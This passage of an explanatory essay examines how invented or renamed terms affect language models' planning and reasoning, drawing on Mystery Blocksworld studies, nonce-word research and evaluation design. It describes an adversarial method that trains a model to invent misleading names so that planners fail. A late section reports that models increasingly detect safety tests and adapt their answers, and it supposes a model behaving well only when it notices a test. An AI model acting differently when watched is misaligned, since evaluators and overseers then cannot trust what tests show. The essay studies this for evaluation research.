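GPT-4.1 solved nearly as many ordinary puzzles as QwQ-32B but only about half as many renamed ones. QwQ-32B wrote an average of about 16,000 tokens on the renamed puzzles and 3,600 on the ordinary ones. One of the DeepSeek reasoning models fell from 81% on the ordinary puzzles to 8% on the renamed ones, so being a reasoning model was not enough by itself.

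These results continue a pattern from 2024. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that the best ordinary model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.5% of Blocksworld problems. Such models did very poorly on the mystery version, which the paper takes as a sign that they were retrieving something like a remembered plan. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was the first to make real progress. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 ordinary problems and 52.8% of the mystery problems, where earlier models had solved a few percent at most.

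### Why some names are worse than others

If the only difficulty were learning nine new words, a model should perform about equally well with any nine words. To test this, Kharlapenko and colleagues used Claude to help make more sets of names and ran QwQ-32B on a total of 20 sets. The table shows a selection.

| Pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65 |
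| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48 |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47 |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33 |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29 |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27 |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14 |
| harvest, ignite, carve, suspend | 11 |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7 |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5 |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5 |

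(The original names score 33% here and 35% in the comparison of models.)

With the random strings excluded, accuracy ranged from 5% to 48% on puzzles with identical solutions. Accuracy was low with names from gardening and the law courts. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that the model is less able to ignore the words' usual meanings when the words belong together.

The gardening names show how this might happen. A gardener would plant, nurture, prune and then harvest. In the puzzle, these actions pick up a block, stack it, unstack it and put it back on the table, which is often legal but achieves nothing. The names "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast" don't suggest a routine like this.

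The pattern has exceptions. The cooking names also form a coherent story but scored 27%, slightly above the average of 25% for the 14 sets of English words in the main experiments. "Harvest, ignite, carve, suspend" form no obvious story but scored 11%. Coherence is also hard to measure, and the researchers relied partly on Claude to judge how closely the words were related.

Models probably did badly on one of the worst sets for a simpler reason. It uses "release" for picking up, "grasp" for putting down, "separate" for stacking and "combine" for unstacking, so each name is roughly the opposite of what the action does. A clear block is "occupied" and an empty hand is "crowded". Here the usual meanings do make a particular mistake more likely, much as knowledge of real ice makes the answer "at the surface" more likely. A model that reverts to the ordinary sense of "release" even once will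 put a block down when it should pick one up.

The score with nonce words was 29%, close to the average for English words. Misleading meanings therefore can't explain most of the drop from 96%, since "flixate" and "grample" have no meanings. The difficulty seems to come from either using unfamiliar labels for everything or the more formal wording of the rules.

The random strings gave the best result because QwQ-32B recognised Blocksworld in those puzzles, matched each string to the action it stood for, and solved the puzzle in ordinary terms, using only about 2,000 tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues infer that the training data contained some version of the disguised puzzle, and *Planning in Strawberry Fields* had used a randomised version the year before the model came out. The researchers didn't see the model recognise the puzzle under the other names, and they left the random strings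 out of their further analysis. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy might have wrongly concluded that meaningless names are easy to reason with.

### What happens to a renamed word during reasoning

Kharlapenko and colleagues also examined how QwQ-32B represents words like "attack" during its reasoning. At regular points, they averaged the model's activations wherever the word occurred. They subtracted the average for all four actions, which left whatever distinguished "attack" from the other three. They did the same for every set of names and compared the results using cosine similarity, the measure that Bertolazzi and colleagues had applied to validity and plausibility.

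"Attack" and "illuminate" both stand for picking up a block, but the model's representations of them had little in common early in its reasoning. They became more alike until about 7,000 tokens in, when the similarity levelled off. Around then, the model typically stopped examining single actions and started building chains of them. Over the same period, the representations of different actions within a puzzle moved apart. The representations of the renamed actions also came to resemble those of the real "pick up" and "put down" well into an ordinary puzzle.

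So the model seems to build up a representation of what an action does in the puzzle that depends less and less on the action's name. When QwQ-32B's base model read QwQ-32B's reasoning, its representations changed in nearly the same way, only a little more slowly, so this ability didn't come from training the model to reason. The reasoning model's advantage may be that it writes enough text for the change to happen.

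The change might still have been a by-product with no effect on the answers. To find out, the researchers used steering, which means altering a model's activations while it runs. They took representations from about 7,000 tokens into puzzles the model had solved and inserted them much earlier, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, in 100 other puzzles. At each occurrence of a renamed word, the calculation was

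new activation = ⅔ × original activation + ⅓ × late representation,

which they then rescaled to the original size. If the late representations contain useful information about the actions, having them early should help.

At layer 20, representations averaged over all the sets of names raised accuracy slightly, by 1.8 percentage points, and those from the same set raised it by 1.6. Random numbers lowered it by 0.4. Accuracy on the original mystery names rose by as much as 11 points, but that figure is from the best of four layers, and accuracy on some other sets hardly rose.

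The statistical evidence is weak. The researchers tested two kinds of representation at four layers, and three of the eight average gains were significant at the usual 5% level, but none would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests. In a smaller experiment, they gave each action a different action's representation, and in the later layers this helped about as much as the correct representation did.

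Two other experiments support the idea more clearly. When the researchers subtracted the late representations instead of adding them, accuracy fell by 2.9 points more than when they subtracted mismatched ones. When they replaced the activations for the renamed words with representations shared by all the sets of names, the model did better with the correct representations than with mismatched ones.

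Together, the experiments make it likely that the new representations help QwQ-32B solve the puzzles, but they don't show that these representations account for much of its lead over ordinary models. The model still solved a reasonable share of puzzles when one representation replaced those of all four actions, so it evidently has other ways of keeping track of the actions.

### Replacing the names gradually

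Mystery Blocksworld changes all the names at once, but Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced them in stages in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older non-reasoning model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing a growing share of the action and fact names with meaningless labels such as "act3" and "pred7". A program then carried out each plan to check it.

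| Share of names replaced | Valid plans | Valid plans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 of 40 | 67.5 |
| A quarter | 25 of 40 | 62.5 |
| Half | 19 of 40 | 47.5 |
| Three quarters | 15 of 40 | 37.5 |
| All | 16 of 40 | 40.0 |

This comparison is better matched than the one between the two PlanBench prompts, because the wording and the problems stay the same and only the names change. The overall fall of 11 problems is large enough to take seriously, but 40 problems are too few to show whether performance falls steadily as more names are replaced or mostly once half of them are. Debnath and colleagues rely only on the difference between the first and last rows.

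The model always answered. Its additional failures were plans containing badly formed actions or actions the rules didn't allow at that point. Using an original name such as "pick-up" after it had been replaced also counted as an error, so an otherwise correct plan written with the old names would have failed.

Some of the fall may be due to Debnath and colleagues limiting the model's output to 2,048 tokens. QwQ-32B used about eight times as many on an average renamed puzzle. The size of the fall may also not carry over to other problems. In a separate comparison that used different problems for the two versions, the same model solved 30% of the ordinary ones and 35% of the renamed ones, which Debnath and colleagues can't explain.

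### How far the strongest models have closed the gap

Most of these models are small or old by current standards. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested much stronger models on much harder problems, and later added results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. They wrote 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld, Sokoban (a box-pushing game) and package delivery by truck. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. In a second version of the problems, random strings replaced the name of every action, fact and object. Each model had one attempt at each problem and could not use tools.

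| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

The gap has nearly closed for the best model in this test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 245 problems with ordinary names and 231 with random strings. Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planning program, solved 234 in either version. Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop may be chance, because results in single domains moved in both directions. In Blocksworld, for example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 problems with ordinary names and 39 with random strings.

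Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Its reasoning showed that, like QwQ-32B, it had recognised some of the renamed domains. It consistently identified four of the eight, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from the structure of their rules. But recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, because the number of problems it solved fell by seven both in those four domains, from 104 to 97, and in the four it never recognised, from 141 to 134.

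In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly by describing it as a problem about rearranging a graph, a network of linked points. The table became a "root node", the hand a "transfer node", and unstacking a block became detaching a node. With the ordinary description, Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plans for problems that required building a tower of more than 100 blocks. With the graph description, it also found shortest plans but began to fail occasionally at about 90 blocks and failed consistently beyond 150.

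The graph terms form a coherent vocabulary, as the gardening terms do, but "detach" describes its action fairly well. A coherent vocabulary may therefore be harmful only when what the words usually imply differs from the rules.

### Random strings and misleading words

Corrêa and colleagues used random strings, and these may be the easier kind of disguise for a strong model. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a planning system built around the open model gpt-oss-120b. On Blocksworld, it solved every problem with ordinary names and every problem with gibberish names, but only 76.7% with misleading English words. (GPT-4o, prompted directly, solved 34% with ordinary names and none with either disguise.)

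Results with misleading words vary widely, even among recent models. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, gave models three runs of 50 Mystery Blocksworld problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% without outside help, so renaming can have lowered its score only slightly. GPT-5.4 solved only 33.3%.

GPT-5.4's result is probably weak evidence about the effect of names, because the model also solved only 21.3% of problems in a domain with ordinary names, about moving crates between depots. It averaged about 28% across four kinds of PlanBench problem, while GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 76.6%. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.4 ran with little or no extended reasoning. The scoring was also less reliable than in the other studies, because GPT-5-mini judged each plan by comparing it with a reference plan, and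 a correct plan can differ from the reference.

In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) produced the hardest names so far by training a small language model to invent names that make other models fail. They rewarded it whenever a target model produced a bad plan, and gave a further reward for names far in meaning from the originals. A conventional solver confirmed that every renamed problem still had a solution. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in Blocksworld and in Unlock, a simple task where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door.

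| Task and model | Original names | Random English words | Names trained to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 56 | 33 |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92 | 44 | 40 |
| Unlock, DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 73 | 14 |
| Unlock, o4-mini | 93 | 57 | 16 |

The attacking model was trained against a different DeepSeek model and never against o4-mini, so the names exploit a weakness that several models share. A small loss with one kind of name doesn't guarantee a small loss with another. On Unlock, DeepSeek-R1 lost only 10 points with random words but 69 with the trained names. These results don't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro would fail in the same way, because both models in the table date from 2025 and DeepSeek-R1 was also among the models that lost most in the tests with random strings.

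A model can recover much of the accuracy it loses to misleading names if it is told what went wrong. When DeepSeek-R1 could revise its Blocksworld plans after feedback from a checking program, it solved 76% of the problems with misleading names, up from 33%.

Obadinma and Zhu also asked DeepSeek-R1 to translate the misleading names back into ordinary ones. In a task about walking to an object, it recovered most of the meanings, including in problems where the names had made its plans fail. When it then planned with its own translations, it usually succeeded. It could evidently work out what the names stood for and could also plan, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. The request to translate may also have helped by implying that the strange names had ordinary meanings, which the original problem did not indicate.

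## Where the comparison with Blackacre fails

A lawyer could rename Blackacre "Plot 7" without changing any right over the land, because writer and reader agree to treat the name as a bare label. A language model's answers, however, can depend a great deal on the name, as the results with renamed puzzles show. The model's training text may describe the lawyers' convention, but the model has also learned whatever else that text associates with the name, and those associations may still affect its answers.

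### What "Blackacre" and "widget" already mean

A law student who sees "Blackacre" recognizes the problem as an exercise in property law. A model can learn the same association, since the word seldom appears outside such exercises and writing about them. This probably helps with ordinary problems, because the model was trained on many similar ones, but it could lead to wrong answers when a problem changes the law.

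If Buller's story about the right of way stipulated that such a right survives even when its holder buys the land it crosses, A could still cross White Acre after buying it and transferring it back. Under the real rule, the purchase ends the right, so the fallback answer is "A can't cross". For a model that has learned the real rule, Blackacre is then more like the ice cube, a familiar object with a familiar answer, than like the brolp.

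"Widget" is ambiguous in a simpler way, because a problem about a phone company that sells widgets could be about physical goods or software. A student who isn't sure can ask the teacher, but a model in a test usually has to pick one meaning.

A placeholder can also have a history that the people who use it don't know. The law professor K-Sue Park points out in *The History Wars and Property Law* (2022) that *White Acre vs. Black Acre* is the title of a proslavery novel from 1856, one of several replies to *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. William Burwell, a slaveholder who served in the Virginia legislature, wrote it as an allegory in which White Acre is an incompetent northern farm and Black Acre is a southern plantation with loyal, hardworking slaves. Park thinks the novel probably had some influence on what the two names suggested to people, at least as much as the old terms for crops did.

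But lawyers had been using the names for more than two centuries by then. Park acknowledges this, and cites Coke and Buller, but calls the names infrequent in English treatises. That is disputable, because they also appear in the large digests of English law by Matthew Bacon and Charles Viner. *The Plain Dealer*, a seventeenth-century comedy, has a litigious character called Widow Blackacre, a joke that works only if the audience knows the word. Burwell's subtitle, "A Case at Law", suggests that he took the names from lawyers.

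So the novel isn't the source of the placeholder, but Park only suggests that it added an association later, which the earlier law books can't rule out. She gives no direct evidence that it did, and one novel is unlikely to have much effect on a model's answers about easements. Still, a lawyer who has never heard of Burwell can't be influenced by him, whereas the novel may be in a model's training data even if the evaluator hasn't read it.

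### Meaning in sounds and word parts

An evaluator can avoid this kind of history by inventing a word, but an invented word may still suggest a meaning. "Blackacre" combines "black" and "acre", yet law students don't infer that the plot is an acre of dark soil. Models may not ignore such hints as reliably.

Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2025), in *Iconicity in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 invent words for 68 meanings in the language of an imaginary South American tribe. The prompt described a language in which people could guess what a word meant from its sound. For "movement", GPT-4 invented "looana", which it explained as a long, flowing word. The researchers did this once in Czech and once in German, producing two sets of words. They showed 672 Czech and German speakers two real words and two invented ones at a time and asked them to match the pairs. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet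 did the same task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

| Who matched the words | Words invented in Czech | Words invented in German |
|---|---|---|
| Czech speakers | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| German speakers | 68.7 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4 | 75.1 | 80.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5 | 82.2 |

In an earlier experiment with the same method, Czech speakers scored between 57% and 61% on real words from Turkish, Japanese and Hindi. The invented words were therefore easier to guess than real foreign ones, and the models were better at guessing them than people were. Some of the models' success came from a simple cue, word length, because longer invented words tended to go with longer real words. Of the cues the researchers measured, this one affected the models' results most.

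In a second study, *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) looked for such meanings inside a model. They used people's ratings of how strongly real words relate to each of 11 senses and parts of the body, and trained a small network to predict these ratings from the way BERT, an older language model, represents each word. They then applied the network to nonce words. It rated "crilollering" as strongly related to hearing, for example, and "sweadles" to the hands and arms. When 281 students chose which nonce words best fitted each sense or body part, their choices correlated with the network's predictions for six of the 11. The correlation was 0.69 for hearing and 0.73 for feelings inside the body, but there was no significant correlation for touch or smell.

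Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with Italian. In their first experiment, people and models saw a real word and chose which of two nonce words was closer to it in meaning. For example, they chose whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" was closer to "alcolismo" (alcoholism). In the second experiment, they saw a nonce word and chose between two real words. Sixty native speakers took part in each experiment.

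When both options were nonce words, the five models agreed with individual people between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time. Only Minerva-7B, a small model trained largely on Italian, did significantly better than chance. fastText, a much simpler program that represents a word by its overlapping groups of letters, agreed with people 66.3% of the time. The highest possible score was only about 70%, even for a program that always chose the majority answer, because people often disagreed with each other. The models did somewhat better when the options were real words, with a best score of 59.7% against 58.1% for fastText.

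Chen and colleagues suggest that the way models split up words may be the cause. GPT-4o splits the made-up word "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", and "etta" is a real Italian ending for small things. But it splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which means anything. Another possible cause is that most of the models were trained mainly on English.

A model might have consistent associations with a nonce word even if its agreement with people is low. Each model answered every question three times, and flipping a coin would give three matching answers on a quarter of the questions. o4-mini gave three matching answers on between 16% and 32% of them, so it seems to have been mostly guessing. GPT-4o did so on 60% with one of the two prompts, so it may have had preferences that people didn't share, although a tendency to choose the option on one side could produce the same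 result.

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because their words and procedures differed. GPT-4 had been told to make its words suggestive, and the models could write about how each word sounded before they answered. Chen and colleagues used words from a program that only imitates Italian spelling, matched the two nonce words for length, and asked for an immediate answer. Ordinary computer-generated nonce words therefore probably have almost no associations for models like these, while words that a person or a model makes up by ear may have some. All of these models are now old. None of the three studies defined the invented words, so they can't show whether a faint association would persist after a clear stipulation.

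Recognisable word parts are a bigger worry than sounds. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 recent Korean words and tested 21 models on them, including words that appeared only after a model's training data ended. Given only the word, commercial models could define 19.5% of these later words whose parts made the meaning fairly clear, but only 1.9% of those whose parts didn't. A made-up word like "snowspoon" also has an apparent meaning, so an evaluator who stipulated that a snowspoon was a kind of hat would accidentally create an altered object.

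Kim and colleagues also conclude that a model may keep its existing analysis of a familiar word even when given the correct definition. They asked models how words were formed, such as "gapbunssa", which means a sudden awkward silence and keeps one syllable from each of three words. Adding the correct definition raised the commercial models' average accuracy by 10.8 percentage points for words newer than their training data but by only 3.3 for older ones.

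This is partly because a definition doesn't help a model that already knows the word. Supplying the definition added only 0.2 points for older words a model could define, compared with 5.3 for those it couldn't. But when the researchers gave GPT-5.6 sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash both the definition and the word's actual parts, the models corrected only 20% to 31% of the older words they were still getting wrong. Some of those words were borderline cases on which human annotators also disagree. The task was also to analyse how a word was built, not to use a stipulated meaning, so the results are only indirect evidence about how models handle a hat called a snowspoon. PaLM's extra errors when a real word got a new definition are more direct evidence, though PaLM is a much older model.

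### Invented things that models treat as real

A lawyer asked which county Blackacre is in will reply that the problem doesn't specify one. Models are often less careful with invented things. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made more than 60,000 names for things that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining pieces of real names. They asked models either whether the thing existed or a question that assumed it did, such as what it meant or where it was discovered. The table gives, for some of the 21 models, the percentage of answers that treated an invented technical term as real.

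| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where was it discovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4 | 55 | 55 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9 | 67 | 43 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 35 | 2 | 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 9 | 4 | 3 |

GPT-OSS-20B almost always recognised that a term was invented when asked whether it was, but it usually supplied a place of discovery when the question presumed there was one. Invented dates and places are harder to excuse than answers about meaning, some of which are defensible. For example, a reader could sensibly guess the meaning of "levamisole dermatitis", one of the invented terms, because levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin.

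Models that often declined to answer questions about invented terms also tended to decline questions about rare real ones. The correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.32 between invented and common terms. A model may therefore treat an unfamiliar word as a real one it has learned little about, whereas a lawyer knows there are no facts about Blackacre to recall.

Jung and Gonen's prompts didn't stipulate anything, so the models had no particular reason to think the terms were invented. In a test with stand-in objects, accepting that dorvels exist is correct. The model could still fail by adding a property that the problem left out, such as a colour. It could also take "dorvel" for a misspelling and answer about a real thing with a similar name, which Jung and Gonen saw some models do.

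### When a stand-in becomes well known

The more lawyers use Blackacre, the more useful it becomes to them, because nobody has to explain it any more. But publishing a test can make its stand-in object less useful, since later models may learn about the object from the paper, copies of the questions and other people's discussions.

The wug is a bird-like animal in a famous drawing, so a model asked about wugs that are a kind of soup has to set that association aside. Mystery Blocksworld has been public for years, and a model could have read that "feast" means "unstack". PhantomBench's invented terms will have the same problem, and Jung and Gonen designed their method to produce new terms partly because a fixed list might end up in training data.

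Recognition can raise or lower a score. A model may remember the answer, as several models probably did with the published tax questions. It may also translate the puzzle back into its ordinary form, Blocksworld, and solve that, as QwQ-32B did when the names were random strings. This is a good way to solve the puzzle, but the score then no longer measures how well the model reasons about unfamiliar actions. If the evaluator has changed one of the rules, the translation can lead to a wrong plan, because the model may bring back the old rule along with the old names.

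To check whether a model recognises the puzzle, an evaluator can leave out the rules and ask what "feast" does in a puzzle that also has the actions "attack", "succumb" and "overcome". Only the specific correct answer counts as evidence, because PhantomBench gives good reason to expect that some models will offer an explanation whether or not they have seen the puzzle. A wrong answer doesn't rule out recognition, since a model might recognise the puzzle only when given the full rules.

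### Artificial names as a sign of a test

"Blackacre" is supposed to show that a problem is an exercise. A student who notices this will stop wondering about the real world and work from the facts given, which is what the examiner wants. An evaluator, however, usually wants to know what a model will do in ordinary use.

OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give the answers that evaluators expect. The same report warns developers that inconsistent data can reveal a test. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of models before release indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which could make it harder to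 spot a model that behaves differently outside a test.

It is reasonable to infer that names are one of the signs by which a model recognises a test, though nothing above establishes this. Words like "dorvel" appear mostly in puzzles, experiments and fiction, and a model trained to predict text should have learned that. A company called Zibber Industries probably looks less real to it than one called Harwick Tools.

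In most of the reasoning tests described so far, an artificial name can't add much, because a prompt that begins "For this problem, suppose" already makes it clear that the case is hypothetical. The name matters more if the evaluator wants to predict how a model will read a real contract, where a definition on page two changes the meaning of a common word and nothing marks it as a puzzle. If an odd name leads the model to work strictly from the stated facts, it will score higher on the test than on the contract. An artificial name could do more damage in a safety test, where the scenario is meant to seem real, since the model might behave well only because it has noticed the test.

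### Choosing the names

The simplest protection against recognition is to use new names for every test. Jung and Gonen searched for each of their terms in Dolma, a text collection of more than two trillion tokens, and kept only those that didn't appear in any of four capitalisations. The search misses variant spellings and anything written after 2023, and it needs a lot of storage, so an evaluator with only a few names to check may prefer a web search. Marklová and colleagues note, though, that practically every short string of letters is used somewhere online, so they accepted words with few uses and no related meaning.

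An evaluator can then publish the program that generates the names rather than a fixed list of them, much as the program behind the rolang statute can produce a new statute for each test. But new names won't disguise a well-known set of rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Blocksworld from its structure, so hiding that puzzle would also require changing a rule, perhaps by limiting how many blocks can be on the table. The evaluator would have to check that the usual plan breaks the new rule and that some other plan still works.

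Fresh names can still have associations, and swapping the names is a good way to measure them. In half of the parcel-depot problems, a dorvel might weigh 200 kilograms and a frimble 2 kilograms, and in the other half the weights would be reversed. Suppose a model is right about dorvels 94% of the time when they are heavy and 86% of the time when they are light. If frimbles show the opposite pattern, the model probably associates "dorvel" with heaviness more than "frimble". If the model also does better with heavy frimbles, the cause is more likely to be the weight or the sticker colour than the name. When the evaluator averages over both halves, a name's association helps about as often as it hurts.

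The evaluator should use several sets of names and report the range of scores as well as the average, because QwQ-32B's accuracy on identical puzzles varied so much with the choice of words. It also helps to include different kinds of name. In *Signal in Noise*, Chu, Srinivasa Desikan and colleagues (2022) studied CharacterBERT, a version of BERT that reads words letter by letter. Its representations of nonce words lay between those of real words and random strings. A classifier trained to tell real words from random strings put 12,894 of 20,000 nonce words with the real words. Random strings may therefore have fewer associations, at least for a model of this kind, but they also look the most artificial.

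Versions with familiar objects are also useful because nobody would mistake "piano" for an invented word. If a model follows stipulations about dorvels but not about pianos, its knowledge of pianos may be interfering, or the strange name may have helped by marking the problem as a puzzle. A third version could separate these explanations by using an invented name that looks ordinary, such as a product called the Harwick 40 on a delivery note. The model hasn't learned how much a Harwick 40 weighs, so if it does as well as with the dorvel, the strangeness of "dorvel" didn't help. If it does clearly worse with otherwise identical wording, the model may be reasoning more carefully when a problem looks like a test.
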